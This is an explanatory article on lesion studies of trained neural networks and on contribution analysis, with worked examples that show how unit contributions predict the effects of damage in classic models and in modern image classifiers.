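# Lesion Studies of Trained Neural Networks and the Prediction of Damage from Unit Contributions

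## How networks are damaged and what the damage is meant to reveal

In a lesion study of an artificial neural network, researchers train a network on a task, deliberately damage it, and use its errors to infer how the undamaged network did the task. The damage, called a lesion or an ablation, usually consists of deleting some of the network's processing units or connections. The method comes from neuropsychology, the study of what people can and cannot do after a stroke or other brain injury. Psychologists began applying it to computer models in the late 1970s, and engineers now use it on image classifiers and language models. In a related method, contribution analysis, researchers leave the network intact and measure how much each unit adds to each output, hoping to predict what a lesion would do.

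Many early experimenters wanted to model patients with brain damage. A network that reads words aloud correctly gives some support to a theory of reading, and it gives more if, once damaged, it misreads words as patients do. Other experimenters are interested only in the network itself and want to know what each part does. Both groups infer mechanism from errors, and this inference has several weaknesses.

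### A network with one hidden layer

Most of the classic experiments used a feedforward network with one hidden layer, in which activation runs only from input to output. The input units represent the item, such as the letters of a word, and the output units represent the answer, such as the word's sounds. The hidden units sit between them.

Every hidden and output unit does the same arithmetic. For an output unit that receives connections from n hidden units, it is:

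S = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

y = 1 / (1 + e^(−S))

h₁ to hₙ are the activations of the hidden units for the current input pattern, w₁ to wₙ are the connection weights, and S is the output sum. The constant b is the unit's bias, which older papers call its threshold. The second line is the sigmoid function, which turns any sum into an activation y between 0 and 1. A sum of 0 gives 0.5, a sum of 2.2 gives about 0.9, and a sum of −2.2 gives about 0.1. In *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, a review chapter on these experiments, Bullinaria counts a response as correct if units whose target is 1 have sums above 2.2 and units whose target is 0 have sums below −2.2. The margin is how far a sum is beyond its limit of 2.2 or −2.2.

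Training sets the weights. For each training pattern, the program compares the outputs y with their targets t and computes an error, commonly E = ½Σ(t − y)². It then changes every weight by a small step in the direction that reduces the error, Δw = −η ∂E/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. Nobody decides what any hidden unit will represent. One of Bullinaria's networks has 10 input, 100 hidden and 10 output units, so training produces a list of 2,000 weights and 110 biases.

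Because all the patterns adjust the same weights, training on one item changes performance on others. Bullinaria took a half-trained reading model and tracked its error on the word "tint". Extra training on "dint" lowered the error, extra training on "pint" raised it, and extra training on "comb" made little difference. Over a whole vocabulary, the adjustments for words that follow a common rule add up, while those for exceptions partly cancel. Regular and frequent items therefore finish training with wide margins and rare exceptions with narrow ones. This difference is present before the network is damaged and strongly affects which items fail first.

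### Forms of damage

*On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks* (Guest, Caso and Cooper, 2020) surveys how modellers damage networks and finds five common forms of damage. A single number sets the severity of each.

| Form of damage | What the experimenter does | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Severing connections | Sets each weight to zero with probability q | q |
| Removing units | Picks each unit with probability q and sets all its outgoing weights to zero | q |
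| Noise on weights | Adds a random (Gaussian) number to every weight | variance σ² |
| Noise on activations | Adds a random (Gaussian) number to the activations of units | variance σ² |
| Scaling weights | Multiplies every weight by a factor s between 0 and 1 | s |

Scaling is the only deterministic method of the five. With the others, two lesions of equal severity affect different weights or add different noise, so the experimenter has to lesion the network many times at each level of severity and average the scores. Modellers normally leave the biases intact, since these determine how a unit behaves when it receives no input.

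Suppose an output unit with a target of 1 has a bias of −0.5 and receives input from three hidden units with activations of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8 and weights of 4, −3 and 1. The output sum is −0.5 + 3.6 − 0.6 + 0.8 = 3.3, which is comfortably correct. Removing the unit that adds 0.8 leaves 2.5, which is still correct. Removing the unit that adds 3.6 leaves −0.3, which is an error. Removing the unit with the negative weight raises the sum to 3.9, which slightly improves the response. Halving all three weights gives 1.4, which is also an error, even though no unit has been removed.

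Early results suggested that the form of damage does not matter. Plaut and Shallice got equivalent deficits from severing connections, removing units and adding noise to weights in their model of deep dyslexia, a reading disorder. In 1995 Bullinaria and Chater attributed the differences among five forms of damage to random factors in applying them. For years most modellers assumed without comment that the forms were equivalent. Guest and colleagues tested this assumption on a model of semantic knowledge by Lambon Ralph and colleagues, who had used two forms of damage to represent two brain diseases. In that model, weight noise impaired the naming of animals more than the naming of artefacts, while severing impaired both. One of two replications reproduced the pattern. But when Guest and colleagues trained the network on the items from an earlier version of the same model, severing impaired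 artefacts more than animals. The contrast depended on statistical properties of the training items, so it is poor evidence that severing resembles one disease and noise another. In a second model, of routine action sequences, every form except scaling had equivalent effects. Because the form of damage matters in some networks and not in others, modellers have to check its effect.

### Focal and diffuse lesions

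Neurologists distinguish focal from diffuse brain damage. A focal lesion destroys one confined region, as a stroke does, while diffuse damage affects many separate elements over a wide area, as in Alzheimer's disease. Small (1991), in *Focal and Diffuse Lesions of Cognitive Models*, applied the distinction to networks and complained that modellers had ignored it, taking care to give their networks a plausible anatomy but then damaging them in implausible ways. One had simulated aphasia, a loss of language that typically follows a stroke, by adding noise to connections, which produces a diffuse lesion rather than a focal one.

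Small pointed out that "location" in a network can mean a place in the cognitive theory (the part that stores word sounds), a place in the computation (the input layer), or a region of the diagram, such as its bottom left quadrant. Although damaging a region of the diagram sounds the most arbitrary, Small thought it might be the most accurate way to imitate a stroke, because strokes follow the blood vessels rather than functional divisions. A modeller can also select weights by value and damage, for example, only the negative ones. Removing a few hidden units counts as focal damage only if the units are neighbours, and units in a plain hidden layer have no neighbours because each one connects to every input and output.

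*Patterns of Functional Damage in Neural Network Models of Associative Memory* analyses a memory network whose units have positions in space, so the geometry of a lesion can matter. The analysis predicts that several focal lesions do more harm than a single one of the same total size, and that slits do more harm than rounder holes. It also predicts that losing a given fraction of units does less harm to a large network than to a small one.

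Small's own experiment used a vision network with two separate partitions, one to identify an object and one to locate it, which shared only their input units. Focal damage to either partition disrupted that partition's task, a result the wiring made almost inevitable. The diffuse lesions were more informative because they targeted neither partition but still impaired identification disproportionately, just as patients with Alzheimer's disease tend to lose object recognition before spatial orientation. Small concluded that an uneven deficit need not mean that a disease affects one part of the brain more than others. Identification may simply have been the more fragile task, but that would still mean that an uneven deficit arose without an uneven lesion.

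### From a deficit to a function

The reasoning that neuropsychologists apply to patients, and that lesion studies of networks inherit, runs in three steps:

1. A lesion at X impairs task A.
2. So the system needed X for A.
3. So X performs part of A.

The move from step 1 to step 2 assumes that the trouble lies at X. In *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, Farah (1994) called this the locality assumption, meaning that the undamaged components keep working as they did before the injury. Farah argued that it is probably false of the brain in general, because the parts interact. It holds for the hidden units of a feedforward network with one hidden layer, since they receive no input from each other and removing one leaves the activations of the rest unchanged. In a network with feedback or more hidden layers, removing a unit gives the remaining units input that they never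 received in training, so a failure on task A may arise far from X.

Compensation for the loss can also make a lesion misleading. Patients often improve quickly after an injury, and a damaged network can be retrained. Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, found that retraining a damaged network with barely enough units could create, abolish or even reverse a difference between two tasks. When networks had units to spare, retraining always repaired the damage completely. So a test after recovery can show a deficit that the lesion alone did not cause, or no deficit where the missing part had contributed a good deal. Compensation can also happen without learning. Boone uses the term functional robustness for a system's ability to maintain a function despite substantial variation in the parts that sustain it. In a robust system, a harmless lesion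 is weak evidence that the missing part contributed nothing.

A further assumption is that the network stays fixed, so that X in the damaged system is the same part as X in the system one wants to explain. Neuropsychologists have to assume that a patient's mind was organised like everyone else's before the injury. For networks, this kind of assumption is often plainly wrong, because training the same design from different starting weights can produce different hidden units. A result about the seventh hidden unit in one network therefore does not carry over to the seventh in another.

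Bullinaria and Chater trained a network with 16 hidden units to copy eight binary digits, except that when the first four digits were all 1 or all 0, it had to flip the last three. Removing one particular hidden unit produced errors on half of the exceptional patterns and on 0.9% of the ordinary ones. Bullinaria and Chater wrote that a few such units had a large influence on the output but performed no identifiable function on their own, so they rejected the interpretation of this one as an "exception unit". Some of the errors on exceptional patterns were in digits that the network only had to copy.

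### Dissociations

The evidence in these arguments is usually a comparison between two tasks. A dissociation is damage that impairs one task much more than another. In invented scores (percentage correct):

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 100 | 100 |
| Lesion at X | 90 | 35 |

On its own this is weak evidence that X serves Task 2, because Task 2 may merely be harder and so suffer more from any damage at all. A double dissociation, two cases with opposite dissociations on the same two tasks, answers that objection:

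| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion at X | 90 | 35 |
| Lesion at Y | 30 | 85 |

Bullinaria describes a well-known example from reading. One patient, KT, could read every regular word and every invented word but only 47% of irregular words. Another, WB, could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest invented ones. Many neuropsychologists take such a pair of patients as a sign of separate modules, but simulations have cast considerable doubt on that inference.

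Some double dissociations do not even raise the question. Suppose that both tasks draw on a single pool of hidden units, but that Task 1 tolerates small losses and then collapses, while Task 2 declines steadily:

| Share of units removed | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95 | 75 |
| 50% | 55 | 55 |
| 80% | 10 | 35 |

Someone who saw only the top and bottom rows would report opposite dissociations, though the two cases differ only in the amount of damage. This is a resource artefact, which can be detected by comparing the cases within each task. Here the lightly damaged network does better on both tasks, whereas in the double dissociation above, each damaged network does better on one of them. Resource artefacts occur readily in practice. In *Dissociation in Connectionist Systems*, Bullinaria damaged a network trained on frequent exceptions and rare regular items. It did better on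 the exceptions after moderate damage but better on the regular items after heavier damage.

### Why networks suit the method

According to Bullinaria and Chater, an ideal inference from damage would require a theory of what the system computes, an account of how the brain implements it, and detailed knowledge of the injury. With patients, all three are largely conjecture. An experimenter who damages a network has its implementation stored as numbers and knows exactly what damage was inflicted, so only the theory of what the network computes remains open.

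The damage is also reversible. An experimenter can delete a hidden unit, test the network on every pattern it learned, restore the unit and repeat with the next, or separately apply a thousand random lesions of the same severity to one trained network. A patient, by contrast, has one lesion in a location that nobody chose, and usually has no test scores from before the damage.

Karl Lashley, who damaged animals' brains to find where memory is stored, had proposed that intact regions can take over the functions of destroyed ones, which he called equipotentiality. He also proposed a law of mass action, by which performance falls in proportion to the extent of the injury, as W. W. Norton's *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate* recounts. In 1978 Wood took up Lashley's theme by simulating lesions in a small network that associated patterns, and found effects resembling dissociations. The psychologist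 Tim Shallice objected that individual units and connections in such a small network play a part in the whole that they would be unlikely to play in a more realistic one. Researchers have worried ever since that some lesion results may appear only because a network is small.

### Necessity, contribution and computation

Lesion studies often do not distinguish between whether a network needs a part, how much that part contributes, and what it computes. Even for a single output unit, answering one of these questions may not answer the others.

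An output unit with a bias of 0 and a target of 1 might receive 3 from each of two hidden units, for a sum of 6. Removing either one leaves 3, which is still above the limit of 2.2, so the network can do without either one even though each supplies half of the total. Removing both leaves 0, and the response fails. If another output unit has a sum of only 2.3, a hidden unit that adds 0.2 to it is necessary, because removing that unit leaves 2.1. Whether a unit is necessary therefore depends on the margin and the other units present as well as on the unit itself. A lesion experiment that scores responses only as right or wrong cannot distinguish a unit that adds 0.2 from one that adds 5.

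A unit's contribution and the effect of removing it do not show what the unit computes. To find that out, one has to look at which inputs make it active and how the rest of the network uses its output. Suppose that training leaves a hidden unit with an activation close to 1 for every input pattern. Its contribution to an output may be large, and removing it may ruin every answer the network gives, but the unit does not distinguish between inputs and serves only as an extra bias.

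## Measuring contributions in the undamaged network

Recording a hidden unit's activation for every input pattern shows when the unit is active, but not whether its activity has any effect. A unit with an activation of 0.95 and a weight of 0.01 to an output unit adds 0.0095 to the output sum, which is far too little to change a response with an ordinary margin. Weights alone can also be misleading, because even a weight of 5 adds nothing when the sending unit's activation is 0.

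Contribution analysis, which Sanger introduced in 1989 in a paper of that name, uses the product of the two numbers. For input pattern p, the contribution of hidden unit i to output unit j is:

c(p, i, j) = h(p, i) × w(i, j)

Here h(p, i) is the hidden unit's activation and w(i, j) is its weight to the output unit. Sanger also multiplied the product by a sign, which later authors changed or dropped.

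Take an output unit with a threshold of 1.0 (a bias of −1.0) that receives connections from four hidden units:

| Hidden unit | Weight | Activation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| 2 | −2 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The contributions add up to 3.8. Subtracting the threshold leaves an output sum of 2.8, which the sigmoid turns into an activation of about 0.94. Unit 3 is nearly as active as unit 1 but contributes less than half as much. Unit 4 is three times as active as unit 2 but has a smaller effect. Deleting unit 1 would remove its contribution of 2.7 and reduce the output sum to 0.1. Bullinaria and Chater based their predictions of damage on the ratio of a contribution to the output sum, here 2.7 to 2.8.

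### Slicing the array of contributions

A trained network has one contribution for every combination of pattern, hidden unit and output unit, so the contributions fill a three-dimensional array. Sanger computed this array for a small version of NETtalk, Sejnowski and Rosenberg's network for converting written English into speech sounds. According to Shultz and Elman's *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks*, he cut the array into two-dimensional slices, each for a single output unit or hidden unit, and analysed each slice separately.

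An invented network with three patterns, two hidden units (A and B) and two output units shows what the slices reveal:

| Pattern | A to output 1 | B to output 1 | A to output 2 | B to output 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 2.7 | 0.3 | −1.8 | 0.1 |
| q | 2.4 | 0.6 | −1.6 | 0.2 |
| r | 0.3 | 2.7 | −0.2 | 0.9 |

The slice for output 1 consists of the two columns of contributions to that output. Output 1 receives a total of 3.0 for every pattern, but A supplies most of it for p and q, and B supplies most of it for r. A slice by output shows how much each hidden unit contributes to one output. The slice for unit A consists of the two columns of contributions from A, and it shows that A raises output 1 and lowers output 2 on the same patterns. A slice by hidden unit shows how that unit contributes to all the outputs.

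### Three conventions for the sign

Sanger multiplied each contribution by the sign of the target, so that a positive contribution pushes the output towards its correct value. For a target t of 0 or 1, this sign is 2t − 1, which equals 1 when the target is 1 and −1 when it is 0. Shultz and Elman trained their networks on targets of −0.5 and 0.5 and used 2t for the same purpose. Bullinaria, in *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks*, used the sign of the network's output sum instead, so a positive contribution supports whatever answer the network gives.

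The two signs agree whenever the output sum is on the correct side of zero. In the four-unit example the sum is 2.8, so if the target is 1, both signs are positive and every contribution keeps its value. If the target is 0, the network is wrong and the signs differ:

| Hidden unit | No sign | Sign of the target (0) | Sign of the output sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | −2.7 | 2.7 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
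| 3 | 1.2 | −1.2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.3 |

Unit 2 is the only unit that helps if contributions are given the target's sign, and the only one that hinders if they are given the sign of the output sum. Bullinaria chose the sign of the output sum so that positive contributions would always make the output more accurate, but this is true only when the network answers correctly. The choice makes no difference for a fully trained network, but it does for a half-trained or damaged one. If the target is 1 and an experimenter deletes units 1 and 4, the output sum falls to −0.2. The contribution of unit 3 then switches from 1.2 to −1.2 under Bullinaria's convention, although neither its activation nor its weight has changed, while under Sanger's convention it remains 1.2.

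Shultz and Oshima-Takane (1994), in *Analysis of unscaled contributions in cross connected networks*, dropped the sign of the target and reported more interesting insights without it. A positive contribution then raises the output and a negative one lowers it, whatever the correct answer is. One argument for this version is that a trained network computes its output without using targets, so an analysis of that computation should not include them. Shultz and Elman had already considered this argument, and noted that dropping the sign makes it impossible to tell which contributions help and which hinder.

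Dropping the sign also changes which differences between patterns are visible. Suppose a unit contributes 2 when the answer is "yes" and −2 when it is "no". Multiplying by the sign of the target makes its contribution 2 for every pattern, which hides the only distinction the unit makes. But without the sign, slices by hidden unit are nearly useless. Every column is the same list of activations multiplied by a different weight, as in the two columns for unit A above, so the slice adds nothing to the activations and weights themselves. Unsigned contributions are better for finding out what distinctions the units make, and signed ones for finding out which units help on which patterns.

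### Principal components of contributions

Even a single slice can have hundreds of columns. Sanger reduced each one with principal components analysis, a standard method for summarising many correlated variables by a few new ones. The analyst writes the contributions as a table with one row per pattern and one column per contribution, and computes the covariance of every pair of columns:

K(i, k) = average over patterns of (cᵢ − mean of cᵢ)(cₖ − mean of cₖ)

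The principal components are the eigenvectors of this matrix, the directions v for which Kv = λv. The component with the largest eigenvalue λ is the direction in which the contributions vary most from pattern to pattern. Each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. Dividing an eigenvalue by the sum of all the eigenvalues gives that component's share of the variance. A pattern's score on a component is its position along that direction, and a contribution's loading measures how strongly it is associated with the component. Plotting the scores shows which patterns a component separates, and the loadings show which units are responsible for the separation.

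It is a mistake to standardise columns of contributions, although many analysts standardise their columns first and so work with correlations instead of covariances. A column of contributions is a list of activations multiplied by one weight, so its standard deviation is multiplied by the size of that weight. Dividing the column by its standard deviation therefore cancels the weight, leaving at most a minus sign. A unit with a weight of 0.01 then counts as much as a unit with a weight of 3, which is the error that contributions were supposed to correct. Shultz, Oshima-Takane and Takane, in *Analysis of Unstandardized Contributions in Cross Connected Networks*, identified this problem in their own earlier work and repeated the analyses with covariances.

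### Networks with cross connections

Shultz and Elman needed contributions because their networks' hidden units were not arranged in a single layer. They used cascade-correlation, an algorithm by Fahlman and Lebiere that builds a network as it trains. It starts without hidden units and adds them one at a time, choosing the candidate whose activation correlates best with the remaining error. Each new unit receives connections from the inputs and from all earlier hidden units. Every unit, including the input units, also connects directly to the outputs. These cross connections carry out so much of the computation that hidden activations explain only part of how the network produces its outputs.

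Contributions can also be calculated for input units that connect directly to the output, because these units, like hidden units, have an activation and an output weight. Shultz and Elman replaced Sanger's three-dimensional array with a flat table that had one row per pattern and one column per weight into an output unit. They used signed, standardised contributions and kept components with eigenvalues of at least 1.0, so each component accounted for at least as much variance as one standardised contribution. They also rotated the components to make them easier to interpret and discarded those that accounted for little variance. They trained three networks on each version of three problems.

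The first problem was a continuous version of exclusive-or (XOR). The inputs were 100 pairs of numbers x and y, and the answer was positive if one number was high and the other low, and negative otherwise. The signed analysis sorted the patterns into four clusters of 25, one for each quadrant of the input space, but neither of its two components had a clear role. When Shultz and colleagues dropped both the sign and the standardisation, three components accounted for 96.0% of the variance in one network. The largest (44.3%) separated positive answers from negative ones, and the other two followed x (26.1%) and y (25.6%). With unsigned but standardised contributions, the components for x and y had come first and the one for the answer last. This fits the objection to standardising, since taking the weights into account put the distinction that determines the output first.

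In the second problem, the networks compared the sum or product of two digits with a third number and output whether it was greater, less or equal. Networks that only had to add did most of the task through their direct connections, and their hidden unit served mainly to distinguish equality from inequality. For networks that did both operations, the signed analysis found three components, which explained 30.2%, 21.9% and 20.2% of the variance. These separated the answers and the operations only in combination. In the unsigned, unstandardised analysis, one component (51.1%) mainly separated greater from less, and another (20.2%) separated addition from multiplication. Two smaller components followed the two digits. Among the most extreme patterns on the first of these, the digit averaged 8.25 at one end and 0.55 at the other.

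The third and hardest problem has two spirals that wind around each other three times, each consisting of 97 points. The network has to report which spiral a point belongs to. In one set of three networks, the algorithm added between 12 and 16 hidden units to solve it. The networks classified the points correctly, but the signed analysis never separated the spirals. Each component highlighted an hourglass-shaped region covering about half of both spirals.

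A symmetry in the problem explains this failure. For every point (x, y) on one spiral, the point (−x, −y) lies on the other. Shultz and colleagues later found that the two points in each pair have exactly opposite scores on every component of the unsigned contributions. The signed analysis multiplies one point's contributions by 1 and the other's by −1, according to the sign of the target. This makes the two sets of contributions identical, so the analysis could not separate the spirals.

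Unsigned contributions still did not separate the spirals when they were standardised. When they were left unstandardised, six components accounted for 97.9% of the variance in one network. Two of these components, which accounted for 20.7% and 9.8% of the variance, together separated all but 11 points of each spiral. The network classified those 22 points correctly, so the remaining components must have carried the information about them.

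The evidence for the method in these papers is that separately trained networks with different weights and numbers of hidden units yielded similar components that made sense. This evidence is fairly weak because the experimenters knew the structure of each problem in advance and preferred the analysis that recovered it most clearly. Shultz and Elman suggested a stronger test, as did Shultz and colleagues, but neither paper reports running it. If a hidden unit's contributions load heavily on a component, removing the unit should impair the distinction that component makes.

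### Comparing methods on a network that reads aloud

Bullinaria compared several ways of analysing hidden units on one much larger network. It learned to pronounce 2,998 one-syllable English words, one letter at a time, with the neighbouring letters as context. It had 300 hidden units, about ten times as many as the task required, because he wanted a network that would decline gradually when damaged. After training, it pronounced all of these words correctly, including exceptions, and 98.8% of a standard set of 166 invented words. The training words contain 12,744 letters, and each letter in its context corresponds to a point in a 300-dimensional space, with one dimension for each hidden unit's activation. With 76 output units, a full array of contributions would contain about 290 million numbers.

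Bullinaria began with cluster analysis, which groups points by their distance from each other. When he averaged the points for each of the 65 main letter-to-sound pairs, the vowels, consonants and silent letters formed sensible groups. Individual words were less orderly. The analysis split the letter "i" into a long sound, as in "pint", and a short one, as in "tint", but it placed "pint" with "tint", and "give" with "gibe". The network pronounced all these words correctly, although someone relying on the clusters would conclude that it had learned the rules and missed the exceptions. The distances were also too similar to support firm groupings. Among the "i" words, they averaged 3.8 with a standard deviation of 0.8.

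Principal components analysis of the activations had the same problem with exceptions. The first three components accounted for 9.6%, 7.8% and 6.7% of the variance, less than a quarter in total, so a plot of them omits most of the differences between the words. A version of the network with only 30 hidden units did slightly better, with 17.4%, 11.7% and 8.6%. Multi-dimensional scaling, which arranges points on a plane so that the ranking of their distances changes as little as possible, preserved the distances better but still misplaced the exceptions.

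None of these methods uses the output weights, so a difference between two words counts equally whether or not it affects the pronunciation. Discriminant analysis seems to remedy this, because the analyst specifies which groups to separate. It finds the direction in the hidden-unit space that best separates them. Separation is measured by B/S, the share of the variance along that direction that lies between the groups. A value of 1 means that all members of a group have the same position along that direction.

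Bullinaria tried to separate the long "i" from the short one. With 160 points, he obtained a perfect B/S of 1.0000, but he got the same value when he assigned the points to the two groups at random. A direction in this space has 300 adjustable numbers, more than enough to fit any labelling of 160 points. With all 511 training points, B/S was 0.98 for the real groups and 0.61 for random ones, but the direction misclassified new words that the network pronounced correctly. When Bullinaria then generated 14,766 real and invented words, B/S fell to 0.83, and 6,282 of the words were in the range where the two groups overlapped.

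He next adjusted the direction step by step until it classified every point correctly, and B/S fell to 0.73. The items near the boundary were still mostly not the ones for which the network's output was close to ambiguous. The same procedure also found a direction that correctly separated randomly assigned groups, with a B/S of 0.49. Bullinaria attributed this to noise in the network's roughly 270 surplus hidden units. In the version with 30 hidden units, he could not find a direction that separated random groups.

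A direction that an analyst extracts from a network's activations may sort the points even though the network makes no use of it. Repeating the analysis with random labels is an easy check, and Bullinaria recommended it for estimating how far such a direction can be trusted.

Using the output weights avoids the problem. The weights into the output unit for a sound define a direction in hidden-unit space, and a point's position along that direction, minus the threshold, is the output sum for that sound. Bullinaria plotted the words by their output sums for the long and short "i". Every word was on the correct side of the boundary, and the words closest to it included exceptions such as "pint" and words with irregular neighbours, such as "hive". B/S along the diagonal between the two sounds was 0.72, lower than the discriminant analysis had initially achieved. Training does not favour compact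 groups, because output sums of 4 and 10 both produce an activation close to 1.

Bullinaria also measured the angle between each of the two discriminant directions and the direction the network used. The angle was 113° for the standard discriminant and 63° for the adjusted one, where 90° would mean that the directions had nothing in common. In the network with 30 hidden units, the angles were 24° and 3°. Methods that ignore the output weights are therefore least reliable in large networks with more units than they need, which are also the networks that best tolerate damage. An output sum, however, measures how secure a response is but not how much each unit contributes to that security. It also requires a code in which each output unit represents one sound, because no single set of weights corresponds to an answer spread over many output units.

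### Contribution decomposition in deep networks

An early hidden unit in a deep network has no single weight to the output, because its activity passes through many later layers. The usual substitute is the gradient ∂y/∂h, the rate at which an output y changes with the unit's activation h. With one hidden layer, the gradient of the output sum is the weight w, so activation times gradient equals the unsigned contribution in the four-unit example. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) builds on this generalisation in a method called CODEC.

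A gradient taken at a single point can be misleading. If a unit has already driven the output to a plateau, the gradient there is 0 and the unit seems to contribute nothing. Melander and colleagues therefore used Integrated Gradients, which moves the input in small steps from a baseline to the actual image and adds up the effects along the way:

Cⱼ ≈ Σₖ (∂y/∂hⱼ at step k) × (hⱼ at step k − hⱼ at step k−1)

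The approximation used ten steps. Apart from approximation error, the contributions of a whole layer add up to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline. The contributions in the four-unit example add up in the same way. They total 3.8, the difference between the output sum of 2.8 and the output of −1.0 when all four activations are 0.

An image classifier with 1,000 classes has 1,000 output scores, or logits, and Sanger's array would contain separate contributions to each of them. Melander and colleagues avoided this large array by computing contributions only to the logit of the class that the network ranks first. As with Bullinaria's sign, a positive contribution supports the network's answer, whether or not that answer is correct, and the method needs no labels.

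They mainly studied ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. Its layers consist of channels, each of which applies the same feature detector at every position in the image, so for each of 50,000 images they added up the contributions over all positions to get one number per channel. In every layer they examined, contributions were sparser than activations, meaning that a few channels accounted for more of the total, and the sparsity increased with depth. Contributions can be negative even though activations in this network cannot, so a strongly active channel may count against the network's answer. In early layers, channels with large positive contributions at some positions tended to have large negative ones at others, but this relationship weakened with depth.

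Melander and colleagues looked for groups of channels that act together by training a sparse autoencoder for each layer, a small auxiliary network that learns to reconstruct its input from a few active elements. Its encoder converts an image's list of channel contributions c into a list of loadings z and sets every loading below a threshold to 0. The autoencoder then reconstructs the contributions as Dz, and training minimises the squared error ‖c − Dz‖². Each column of D is a mode, a set of channels with fixed relative weights. Unlike principal components, modes need not be at right angles, and there can be more modes than channels. The standard setting used three times as many. The reconstructions accounted for 85% of the variance in contributions on average. The main analyses used only the positive contributions, so channels that suppress an answer do not appear in the modes.

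They then carried out the kind of lesion Shultz and Elman had suggested. For each of the 1,000 classes, they found the mode whose loadings best tracked the class and removed the channels with the largest weights in that mode. For the class "black widow", removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two best modes, greatly reduced accuracy on black widows and left other classes largely unaffected. When they kept only the selected channels, the network could recognise little except black widows. Across the classes, they could abolish recognition by removing fewer channels when they used contribution modes than when they used modes derived from activations. In deep layers, they could also remove the ability to recognise dogs in general.

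These lesions are the strongest evidence for the method. In a deep network, a contribution is an estimate made while every unit is still in place, although Melander and colleagues call it a direct causal measure. The lesions show that the estimate finds channels the network needs, but not that the autoencoder is necessary, because the comparison was with activation modes rather than a plain ranking of channels by their average contribution to the class.

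Results were weaker in ViT-B, a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and processes them together. Removing an entire attention or feedforward layer from one block lowered performance by only about 10%, because a bypass carries information from earlier blocks around it. Contribution modes were still better than activation modes for choosing lesions, although activation modes tracked the classes more closely in most types of layer. In the deeper half of the network, removing the channels in the main stream between blocks that were most prominent in a class's activation mode harmed other classes more than the class itself. Melander and colleagues suggest that these channels represent the class but work against it in the output. If so, removing the unit that responds most selectively to a class can be a poor way to abolish recognition of that class.

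They also applied the method to three-layer networks that predict how ganglion cells, the output cells of the retina, respond to natural scenes. Earlier work had found that hidden units in such models correlate with recordings from real retinal neurons that were not used to fit the models. The modes therefore predict which neurons act together, and physiologists could test these predictions in a real retina.

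Computing the contributions for all 50,000 images in ResNet-50 took about 4.1 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 1.3 hours for a simpler method based on a single gradient. On Gemma-3n, a language model with 5.44 billion parameters, Integrated Gradients took about 8 seconds for an input of 128 tokens (words or pieces of words). Melander and colleagues measured only the running time on Gemma-3n and left decomposing a language model's contributions to future work.

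## Predicting damage in networks with one hidden layer

Deleting a connection from a hidden unit to an output unit takes one term out of the output sum and, in a network with one hidden layer, leaves the other terms unchanged. The new sum is therefore the old sum minus the contribution of the lost connection:

S′ = S − c

In terms of Bullinaria and Chater's contribution ratio, C = c / S, this becomes

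S′ = S(1 − C)

If C is 0.1, the deletion removes a tenth of the sum. If C is 1, the sum becomes 0 and the output is 0.5, halfway between the two answers. If C is above 1, the sum changes sign and the output moves to the wrong side of 0.5. A negative C means the contribution opposed the network's answer, so deleting it moves the sum further from 0.

When an experimenter deletes N connections to the same output unit, their ratios add up:

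S′ = S(1 − C₁ − C₂ − … − C_N)

The sum changes sign when the ratios of the deleted connections total more than 1. Deleting N connections cannot cause this if every ratio is at most 1/N, which is 0.5 for two deletions and 0.1 for ten. Ratios above this limit make a reversal possible, and Bullinaria treats them as a warning that N random deletions may change the output significantly. The limit describes the worst case, since a random choice of connections will usually include some with small or negative ratios.

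### Damage to the four-unit example

In the four-unit example, the bias is −1.0 and the output sum is 2.8. Dividing the contributions of 2.7, −0.4, 1.2 and 0.3 by 2.8 gives ratios of 0.96, −0.14, 0.43 and 0.11. The bias has a ratio of −0.36, and the five ratios add up to 1.

| Units removed | Total of their ratios | Output sum | Output | Fall in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.8 | 0.94 | |
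| 1 | 0.96 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| 2 | −0.14 | 3.2 | 0.96 | −0.02 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 1.6 | 0.83 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 2.5 | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.82 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| 1 and 4 | 1.07 | −0.2 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| 1 and 3 | 1.39 | −1.1 | 0.25 | 0.69 |

Removing unit 1 alone leaves the sum barely positive, and removing unit 4 alone hardly changes it. Removing both makes the sum negative, so an experimenter who removed one unit at a time and recorded only changes of sign would find none. Removing units 1 and 2 together does less harm than removing unit 1 alone, because unit 2's contribution was negative.

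The losses from removing units add up in the output sum but not in the output itself, because the output is a sigmoid of the sum. Removing unit 1 lowers the output by 0.42 and removing unit 3 lowers it by 0.11, a total of 0.53, but removing both lowers it by 0.69. The sigmoid's slope is y(1 − y), which is about 0.05 at a sum of 2.8 and 0.25 at a sum of 0. With unit 1 in place, losing unit 3's contribution of 1.2 moves the sum along a fairly flat part of the curve. Without unit 1, the same loss takes the sum from 0.1 to −1.1, across the steepest part, and lowers the output by 0.28.

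Units 1 and 3 each add a fixed amount to the sum for this pattern, whether or not the other is present. Someone who measured only outputs might wrongly conclude that the two units interact or back each other up. The correct way to predict the effect of a combined lesion is to add up the lost contributions and then apply the sigmoid once.

### Large contributions and small margins

A ratio can be large because the contribution is large or because the output sum is small, as these invented cases show:

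| Contribution | Output sum | C | Sum after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.2 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.3 | 7 |
| 12 | 10 | 1.2 | −2 |

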